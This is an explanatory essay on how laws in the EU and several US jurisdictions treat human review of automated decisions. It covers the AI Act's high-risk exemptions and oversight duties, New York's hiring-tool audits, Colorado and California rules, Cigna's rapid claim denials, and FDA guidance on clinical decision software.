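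Under the Act, a system's purpose is the one its provider intends, much as SAE's levels depend on a carmaker's design intent. But the Act determines that intent from sales materials and public statements as well as from instructions and technical documents. The European Commission adds that terms of service that exclude high-risk uses are not enough to avoid a high-risk classification if the provider's examples or marketing promote those uses. These rules would make it hard for a company to tell a regulator one thing and its customers another, as Tesla did in California.

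### The four exemptions

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only a minor task within an Annex III use. This is where the human's share of the work can reduce the duties. A provider can claim an exemption if it intends the system to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for or finding duplicate documents;
- improve the result of a completed human activity, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished decision;
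- detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, such as an anomaly in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions that an official needs to assess a benefits claim.

The European Commission reads each exemption narrowly. Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" involves a value judgement, so software that does this performs more than a procedural task. Software that proposes a substantially different solution goes beyond improving a person's work. A preparatory tool may supply general information, but a tool that recommends a result in a particular case plays a decisive role in the assessment.

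Human review counts most under the exemption for systems that detect patterns. Such a system may prompt someone to reopen a finished assessment, but the reviewer must then consider the original evidence as well as the discrepancy. Under the other exemptions, human involvement matters only because the software has less to do when a person does the real assessing. A provider cannot obtain an exemption simply by requiring a person to approve the output.

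A system cannot be exempt if it performs profiling, the GDPR's term for evaluating people from their personal data. This rule can apply even to a system that seems harmless to applicants. The draft describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions but also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool stays high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

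The provider decides whether an exemption applies. Before selling the system, it must record the system's purpose, why Annex III covers the system, which exemption the provider relies on and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database. In July 2026 the EU reduced the information required for registration but kept both duties, according to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Authorities can demand the recorded assessment, reclassify the system, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

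Like the AI Act, SAE lets manufacturers classify their own products, but it does not make them publish an entry that customers can check. But an exemption under the Act also relieves the provider's customers of duties. If a provider wrongly exempts a hiring tool and nobody notices, employers will not know that they should train the people who oversee it.

### A CV tool described as "preparatory"

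Suppose a company sells a tool that reads 400 applications for one job, converts them to a common format and scores each applicant's fit with the job description from 0 to 100. Recruiters see the highest scores first but can open any application. The company registers the tool as preparatory because recruiters make every decision.

The exemption depends on what the tool does, and this one evaluates each applicant. The company has a point that a recruiter who reads all 400 applications may get only a convenient order from the scores. But in the European Commission's view, it is enough that an evaluation appreciably influences the process, even if it does not determine who gets the job. One example in its draft is a matching tool that is high-risk even though recruiters may override its rankings. The score is also almost certainly profiling, which would rule out every exemption.

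If the company removed the score, the tool would only convert files, sort degrees into standard categories and put the CVs into a database that recruiters can search. The Commission's draft exempts a tool like this, but it calls the task "narrow procedural" while citing the clause on preparatory tasks, so the Commission has not clearly distinguished the two exemptions.

A search function could still disqualify the tool from the exemption for procedural tasks. If a recruiter searches for "project management" and the tool lists sixty people with the best match first, it is ranking applicants again. The database example does not mention ranked results, but elsewhere the draft excludes tools that rank data from this exemption. An alphabetical list would be safer. The company also could not exempt the file converter by selling it and the scoring program as two products designed to work together,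 because the draft assesses such combinations as a whole.

*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, warns that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect. The provider of the original CV tool must therefore meet all the high-risk duties, including human oversight.

### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

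Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, with suitable interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under Article 14(2), this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Crootof and colleagues complained that lawmakers rarely explain why they want a human in the process, but Article 14 makes clear that the person is there mainly to prevent harm.

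Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. A high-risk system that acts more independently may therefore need stronger oversight, although autonomy does not make a system high-risk. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, to take.

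Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For the CV tool, this means a recruiter must be able to open a low-scoring application and invite the applicant to an interview. A screen that hid every applicant scoring below 60 would make that hard. But recruiters would not have to approve every score, and a human on the loop could satisfy paragraph 4.

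Paragraph 5 is the only paragraph that requires a human in the loop, and it applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Two trained and competent people with the necessary authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration and border control if it would be disproportionate.

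### Article 26: what the deployer must do

An employer that uses the CV tool must assign people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" to oversee it. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the system presents a risk, the employer must suspend its use and report the problem. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and make sure any input data it controls are relevant to the system's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

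For most Annex III systems, Article 86 lets a person significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. The drivers in the Amsterdam cases lacked this right when a human took part in a decision, but Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated. A rejected applicant could therefore ask how her score influenced the recruiter, and the employer could not refuse merely because the recruiter made the final choice.

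A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 by changing a system's purpose to a high-risk one. For example, an employer takes on the provider's duties if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants when the chatbot's maker has clearly and consistently excluded that use. If the maker instead presents the chatbot as suitable for everything, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk from the start where high-risk uses are foreseeable, and the maker would owe those duties.

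A breach of Article 14 or 26 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

### Who controls the causes of automation bias

Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, as far as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) could establish in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They conclude from their legal analysis that the division of duties between provider and deployer does not match the causes psychologists have found for automation bias, because many of those causes lie in the deployer's workplace, while only Article 14, which sets out the provider's duties, mentions the bias.

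The table compares some of the causes they list with the duties in the Act.

| Cause | Who mainly controls it | Duty in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and presentation of results | Provider | Article 14 |
| Instructions and warnings about the bias | Provider | Article 14 |
| Training | Deployer | Article 26, without mention of the bias |
| Workload | Deployer | "Necessary support" in Article 26, at most |
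| Whether reviewers must account for their decisions | Deployer | None specified |
| Tiredness | Deployer and reviewer | None specified |

The provider of the CV tool could warn recruiters about automation bias on every screen, but the warning would do little good if their employer gave each of them 400 applications to review in one morning. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could partly close this gap by reading Article 26 together with Article 14. A deployer would then also have to help its staff stay aware of the bias, because otherwise they would lack the competence and support that Article 26 requires. This reading is plausible, but no court has confirmed it.

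The provider's duty is weak too. Article 14 requires it to enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias, and a provider might decide that a paragraph in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that oversight must be effective, so the measures should reduce the bias. A provider that took this seriously might make reviewers overly suspicious, because it answers to regulators for automation bias but does not bear the consequences when reviewers reject good recommendations. The resulting mistakes would harm the employer and the applicants.

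Proving a breach would be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely shows that a reviewer relied too much on the machine. Rerunning the process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the reviewers' instructions and check time stamps for signs of inattention.

Even an expert reviewer needs some idea of the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of a hiring tool treats results as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the tool fails the provider's test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably decide that the process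 was fair. The employer's reviewer must also apply EU discrimination law, which does not depend on the provider's threshold. If people disagree about the correct result, it is hard to show that a reviewer reached the wrong one through automation bias.

### Presence and the power to override

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that human oversight under EU law could become an "empty shell". They object that Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities", because the same person must monitor a complex system, detect its errors, interpret its output and know when to stop it. They argue that someone who does not fully understand or control the system cannot do all of this.

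Under the Act, a person's mere presence does not count as oversight. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires a human who can override the system. A bank clerk who could confirm refusals but not grant loans would not meet this requirement. The provider would be in breach if its software gave the clerk no way to reject a recommendation, and the bank would be if it withheld the authority to do so.

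That answers the charge for a reviewer who lacks authority, but less well for one who lacks time. If the bank gives the clerk a working override button and full authority to use it, but still expects 300 decisions a day, the software may comply with Article 14. Whether the bank complies with Article 26 depends on whether "necessary support" includes enough time, and the Act sets no minimum. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, adds that a regulator can easily check whether a company has assigned and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer could overturn a result. Records of assignment and training are therefore poor evidence of the ability that the law requires.

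The AI Act removes one reason for hiring such a clerk, because adding one does not change how the Act classifies the bank's software. A provider may still be tempted to understate what its software does.

### Why the high-risk rules apply later

Nobody has yet had to comply with Articles 14 and 26. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect a few days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

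The European Union justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that will assess and supervise high-risk systems. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and the delay leaves time to do that.

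Under the Omnibus, companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, but they must take measures to support that knowledge. Article 26 still sets a stricter training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or performance. The provider defines that purpose, so its stated intention again helps determine which rules apply.

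The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date unless their design later changes significantly, but older ones intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Bauer expects that, until the rules apply, companies will use their contracts to settle whether a human can really take over from a system, if they address it at all.

### The liability proposal that the EU abandoned

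The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator but does not entitle them to compensation. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people sue over harm caused by someone's carelessness with AI. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases they could also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output, leaving the defendant to disprove that link.

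The proposal's preamble excluded harm caused by a person's assessment if the AI had only given advice that the person took into account. Suppose an ambulance service uses software to rate the urgency of emergency calls. The software rates a man with chest pain as low priority, and he suffers lasting heart damage because the ambulance arrives late. The directive could have helped him prove his case if the software had set the priority by itself, but not if a dispatcher had considered the call and accepted the software's advice.

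The Commission reasoned that a victim can trace such harm to a human act, so proving the cause is no harder than in a case without AI. That is true if the dispatcher was careless. But a dispatcher who reasonably trusted the software has done nothing wrong, and the patient then has to find out why the software misjudged his call. The directive would have helped other victims obtain this kind of evidence.

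*Humanwashing*, by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), draws on work by the legal scholar Sandra Wachter to describe the resulting incentive. A company could avoid the directive by saying its system had a "human in the loop", without explaining what the human did. The danger was real but limited. The text referred to a human "assessment", so a court might not have counted a dispatcher who clicked "accept" without thinking. A company that did qualify would have escaped the new rules on proof, but not ordinary negligence law.

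The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and Bauer reports that no successor is planned. The withdrawal removed the incentive, but it also removed the help with evidence in cases where the AI had acted alone.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has kept a different route to compensation in the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a directive from 1985. It still makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness, and it makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it will cover products put on the market after that date.

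The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. As Bauer notes, it provides for disclosure of evidence and for presumptions of defect and causation that a defendant can rebut. One such presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must then show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely.

The man with chest pain could use these rules whether or not a dispatcher had confirmed the software's rating. The manufacturer could argue that the software was only an aid and worked as described, and the man would still have to satisfy the court that it was defective. But if the court found a defect, a mistake by the dispatcher would not reduce what the manufacturer owed him. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, the jury found the driver 67 percent responsible, which cut the compensation Tesla owed by two-thirds.

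A breach of Article 14 of the AI Act may eventually help claimants in such cases. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Annex III classifies software that rates emergency calls as high-risk. If its designers had given the dispatcher no way to change a rating, the patient could argue after December 2027 that the software breached Article 14 and was therefore defective. Courts have not yet decided whether Article 14 counts as a safety requirement of this kind.

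The directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers, but not to an organisation that only uses the product. To sue the ambulance service, the patient would have to rely on national law and usually prove negligence. The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data.

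An applicant rejected because of a faulty CV score usually loses only a job and its wages, and the directive does not compensate for purely financial loss or for discrimination by itself. She could sue the employer under discrimination law, or claim under the GDPR if someone had misused her data. The AI Act will entitle her to an explanation, which might give her the evidence she needs, but it does not give her a right to damages.

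## American rules on hiring, insurance and medical software

Whether several American rules on hiring and medical software apply depends on how much of the decision a person makes. In New York City, for example, a recruiter's involvement can determine whether an employer using a CV-scoring tool has any special duties, whereas under the EU's AI Act it does not change whether the tool is high-risk. In health insurance, the law often requires a doctor to make the decision, which raises the question of what counts as making it.

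### New York's test for hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. A program counts only if employers use its output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" about whom to hire or promote.

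The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, not on the companies that build the tools. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

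The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an "impact ratio". As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8, the threshold in Laux and Ruschemeier's example, as evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

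In ordinary English, a score that a recruiter consults for every applicant might well "substantially assist" the recruiter. The city's enforcement agency chose a narrower meaning in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Under the rule, an employer uses a tool in this way only if it does one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output;
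- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by a person.

Suppose two employers buy the same CV-scoring tool. The first gives the score 40 points out of 100, work experience 30 and a writing test 30, so it needs an audit. The second gives the score 30 points and experience 40, so it does not need one. An employer that gives the score and an interview 50 points each also needs no audit, because neither outweighs the other. An employer could even avoid the audit by merging experience and education into a single criterion that outweighs the score, without changing who gets the job.

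Few recruiters use explicit points, which makes the test harder to apply. A recruiter may believe that experience matters most but read only the 50 applications that the tool ranks highest. The score alone then decides the outcome for the other 350 applicants. The rule probably covers this employer, since in one of its examples a tool that only screens CVs at an early stage needs an audit, but someone would have to know how the recruiter worked to apply it.

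The department had reason to be specific, because "substantially" is vague and employers need to know before they buy a tool whether they must pay for an audit. The department said one of its revisions gave the definition "greater focus", and it later widened the part that deals with the technology. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the public comments which found that industry lobbying shaped the definition.

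### Searching 391 employers for an audit

Enforcement of the law began in July 2023. That autumn, for *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

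The study could not show whether the other 95 percent were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit but be hiding it, or have posted it somewhere hard to find. Notices were even harder to count because employers may send them by email, and the students did not apply for any jobs.

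Only some of these explanations involve a violation, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies without knowing how the employer weighs the score. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but not those in violation.

The researchers also worked with Consumer Reports to email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have had no hiring software of this kind, given its output little weight, or misread the rule. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That alone does not exempt them, because the rule also covers tools whose score outweighs every other criterion.

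The study shows that employers could exempt themselves from the law by how they described their hiring process, but it does not show how many did. Its clearest evidence of changed behaviour is a company that had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere. This was a legitimate way to comply, since the company did not need an audit once it gave up the tool.

Some evidence suggests that employers broke the law. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors reported that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits the published audits, in which only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. An employer with a bad result has a strong reason not to publish it, because a discrimination lawsuit that used the figures as evidence could cost much more than the maximum penalty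 for a year of violations, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500.

The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. But a longer search did not find many more audits. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. They found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, although more than 98 percent of those companies used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may only store applications, and not all of these companies hire in New York, so the gap does not measure the rate of violation either.

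Wright and colleagues recommend basing the law's scope on a tool's purpose, as the EU's AI Act does. Any program that scores or ranks applicants would then need an audit, however little weight the employer claimed to give the score. They concede that the present rule may encourage employers to rely less on these tools. But it also allows two companies to screen an applicant with the same program when only one of them has to have it audited.

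### The Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's system for enforcing its AI hiring law ineffective. The audit covered enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

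The department had relied mainly on complaints and received very few, partly because some never reached it. When auditors telephoned the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls did not get through to the department. Applicants are also unlikely to complain if nobody tells them that a program scored them.

The most serious finding for the law's definition is that the department lacked technical expertise and did not consistently use the help available to it. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that the city's technology office could have helped the department decide whether a particular tool was covered. The 17 potential problems are evidence of poor compliance, but they came from a review of material that companies had posted. They provide no evidence about employers that posted nothing because they had decided, rightly or wrongly,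 that their recruiters gave the score too little weight for the law to apply.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. An inspector would learn much more about the weight of a score by watching a recruiter work through applications than by reading a website. WilmerHale, in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), expects more aggressive enforcement from the department under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff, though that prediction is about the department's work in general.

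### California narrows its definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed a broad definition of automated decision-making technology, but its final definition can exclude software when a qualified person reviews the output. The November 2024 proposal covered software used to "substantially facilitate" a human decision, which included producing a score that was a key factor in the decision.

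Businesses objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the definition. The final rules cover only technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace" it. They define substantial replacement as using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement".

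The agency defined human involvement as requiring a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The clerk in the bank example does not meet this definition because he or she has no authority to grant a loan. The rules therefore still apply to the bank, as they would under the new British test.

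The narrower wording matters more when competent reviewers rely heavily on a score. A recruiter might understand the tool, read each CV and be free to invite anyone to an interview, but still follow the ranking nearly every time. The draft would have covered the recruiter's employer because the score was a key factor. Under the final rules, the employer can argue that its process has human involvement. New York's rule would still apply if the score outweighed everything else.

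California's rules give people a right to opt out of automated decisions in some circumstances and to find out how a business used the technology. The National Law Review tells organisations that they can avoid the resulting duties by involving humans enough in the decisions. This is good evidence that this way of avoiding the duties exists and that lawyers are pointing to it, but not that businesses have escaped them, since they do not start until 1 January 2027.

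California's separate employment discrimination regulations, in force since October 2025, cover even software that only facilitates a person's decision. An employer could therefore be exempt from the duties the privacy agency imposes and still be liable for a tool that discriminates.

### Colorado keeps a broad definition and drops the heavier duties

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, but repealed it before it took effect. The Colorado AI Act would have covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan. To be a substantial factor, an output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome, so a system that scored CVs would not have been exempt just because a recruiter made the final decision.

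Opponents objected mainly to the Act's duties, which would have required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess the systems' impact every year and run risk-management programmes. After two years of attempts to amend the Act, the legislature replaced it with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026.

The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Baker Botts explains that the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses do not count. This is somewhat narrower than the old test, which required only that an output be capable of affecting the outcome. But a score that a recruiter takes into account would usually still qualify.

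Colorado therefore went the opposite way from California, keeping most human-reviewed decisions inside the law but reducing what the law requires. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the state dropped the duty of care and the annual assessments, and only the attorney general can enforce what remains, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) lists the remaining protections as disclosures, an explanation after an adverse outcome, a right to correct data and meaningful human review. An applicant can request that review after a refusal, and she usually keeps the other protections even if a person was involved in the original decision.

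The change also affects who pays. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the new law replaces joint and several liability, which lets a claimant collect the whole sum from any responsible party, with comparative fault. Each party then pays only its own share, as Tesla did for the compensation in the Key Largo case. A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract. The developer of a tool for scheduling interviews therefore has a good defence if an employer uses it to decide whom to reject.

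Colorado's new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

The table shows how these rules would apply to an employer whose recruiter reads every application, can override the tool, and weights the tool's score at 30 points out of 100 and work experience at 40. It also includes two other states that Cunningham and Witt describe.

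| Rule | Is this use of the tool covered? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No, because experience counts for more | In force |
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| California, privacy rules | Probably not | Duties start in January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Would have been | Repealed before taking effect |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Probably | Due to start in January 2027 |
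| Connecticut, SB 5 | Probably, if the score is a "substantial factor" | Due to start in October 2027 |

Illinois forbids employers to use AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to tell employees that they are using AI, though the state has postponed the rules on what the notice must contain. The law applies however much the software contributes to a decision, so an employer cannot avoid it by adding a human recruiter. Connecticut's law makes clear that using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim.

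### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second denial

Health insurers in many American states cannot leave it to a computer to refuse coverage on medical grounds. They must involve a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on what medical directors actually did at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers.

Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check the treatment on a claim against a list of conditions for which Cigna considered it acceptable. When the two did not match, a Cigna doctor could reject the claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 in one month.

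At that average speed, 60,000 denials take 20 hours. The clerk in the bank example had about a minute and a half per refusal, 80 times as long. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said a batch of 50 took ten seconds, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

Cigna said that PxDx speeds up payment by checking whether doctors have submitted the right codes for common, low-cost procedures, and that nobody is denied care because the check happens after treatment. This is partly fair, since a person may add very little to a comparison of two codes, and refusing to pay for a blood test is less dangerous than refusing to allow surgery. But the patient still gets an unexpected bill. It is also hard to see why a doctor had to sign the result if the check is purely clerical. If it requires medical judgement, a doctor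 can't exercise that judgement in 1.2 seconds without the file.

This is much stronger evidence than anything from the hiring rules because it comes from Cigna's own records of what its reviewers did. It shows that a large firm kept human reviewers in the process in name only, and did so on a large scale. It does not show how many of the refusals were wrong or whether Cigna broke the law, which depends on the wording of each state's rules and each insurance plan.

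In May 2023 a House committee demanded documents from Cigna, and its chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, pointed out that about 80 percent of appealed denials under the company's Medicare Advantage plans, which cover older and disabled people, ended in the patient's favour, ProPublica reported. The figure concerned requests for approval before treatment, which PxDx did not handle, and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It still suggests that a proper second review can change many decisions. But only about one in five of those denials led to an appeal, so most patients never got a second review.

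### The lawsuit and California's answer

Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued the company in a federal court in California in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, they alleged that it had failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state insurance regulations require. They also cited their insurance plans, which promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary. In March 2025 the judge dismissed parts of the case and let the rest proceed. The judge considered only whether the complaint described a valid claim and did not decide whether the doctors had done their job.

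The plaintiffs' argument depends on what counts as a doctor's decision. If a signature is enough, Cigna kept its promise all 300,000 times, but if the plan requires a doctor to consider the patient's case, the company's own timings are strong evidence against it. The Amsterdam court took the second approach to Uber's reviewers, though an American court has to start from the wording of the plan. Even patients who win may recover little, because federal law on employer health plans generally limits them to the benefit they should have received, and the doctors who signed are not usually defendants.

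California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024 and in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

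The statute covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI. It could therefore cover a system like PxDx, which compares codes against a list and might not "infer" enough to count as AI in the European Union. The statute also requires a reviewer to consider the patient's medical history, which a doctor who clicks through 50 refusals without opening a file has not done. State regulators may inspect the software that insurers use.

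Companies could still avoid the Act in several ways, though this does not show that any have. The Act sets no minimum time for a doctor's review, so a regulator would have to use logs or interviews to establish what the doctor considered. An insurer could argue that a check on billing codes is not a decision about medical necessity, and Cigna's description of PxDx comes close to that argument. State insurance law also does not cover the many large employers that pay their workers' medical costs themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims.

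### Medical software that a doctor can check

American law lets some medical software avoid regulation because a doctor will review its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps diagnose or treat disease. Makers may need the agency's clearance or approval before selling a device, and must report serious injuries afterwards. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some "clinical decision support" software.

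The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
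4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The first criterion excludes much of the best-known medical AI, including programs that look for tumours in scans, however carefully a radiologist checks the results. The fourth, the one that involves human judgement, requires the software to be "intended for the purpose of enabling" a review. The exemption therefore depends on what the developer designs and intends, not on whether the doctor reads the explanation. Under a test like the ones European regulators apply to the word "solely", it would depend on what the doctor had done.

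The FDA tries to make the intention concrete by recommending that developers state in plain language what the software is for, which data it needs, how they built the algorithm and how well it performed in studies. The output should also point out missing or corrupted patient data. The agency warns against overloading doctors with information, and sometimes expects developers to test whether users can understand the explanation.

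### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. The most important change concerns software that offers only one recommendation. The agency still reads the third criterion as requiring more than one option, because it thinks a single specific answer directs the doctor's judgement. But it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

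A program that recommends a particular antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous prescriptions can therefore be sold without the agency's review. If it also analyses data from a laboratory instrument to identify the infection, it remains a regulated device. The new policy covers programs that predict a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but not those that predict a heart attack within the next 24 hours.

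The 24-hour limit reflects the FDA's view that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning and automation bias gets worse when people must act quickly. The 2022 guidance placed this limit under the third criterion. Covington (2026) observes that moving it to the fourth changes little in practice, and that the FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

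The FDA's attention to time is a strength, since few rules on human review in other fields consider it. But the agency looks at whether the type of decision is urgent, not at how busy the doctor is. Choosing a treatment for chronic back pain is not urgent in the agency's sense, yet a specialist with thirty patients waiting may have no more time to study the software's reasoning than a colleague in the emergency department.

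McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) predicts that more products will reach the market without FDA review. The law firm Katten advises developers who want to avoid device regulation to design their software around the guidance and to invest in labelling and interfaces that support independent judgement. This advice shows that companies can design products to qualify for the exemption, as carmakers can design for Level 2, but not that any company has disguised a dangerous product as advice. A developer who follows Katten's recommendations may even be doing what Congress wanted, by building software that shows the basis for its output.

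Nobody knows how often developers misuse the exemption. A developer that concludes its software is exempt does not have to apply to the FDA or register the product, so the agency has no list of such products to check. Wright and colleagues could not count violations in New York for much the same reason.

### An antibiotic and a missing allergy

Suppose the software recommends one antibiotic, a type of penicillin, for a hospital patient with pneumonia. The patient is allergic to penicillin, but the only record of the allergy is a scanned letter that the software cannot read. The doctor accepts the recommendation within seconds, and the patient has a severe reaction.

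The patient would probably sue the doctor and the hospital for negligence. A reasonable doctor asks about allergies before prescribing penicillin, and the exemption is based on the assumption that doctors rely on their own judgement. The developer can argue that it supplied advice to a professional who was free to reject it. When the law regulates software less because a doctor is involved, an injured patient depends more on proving that the doctor was careless.

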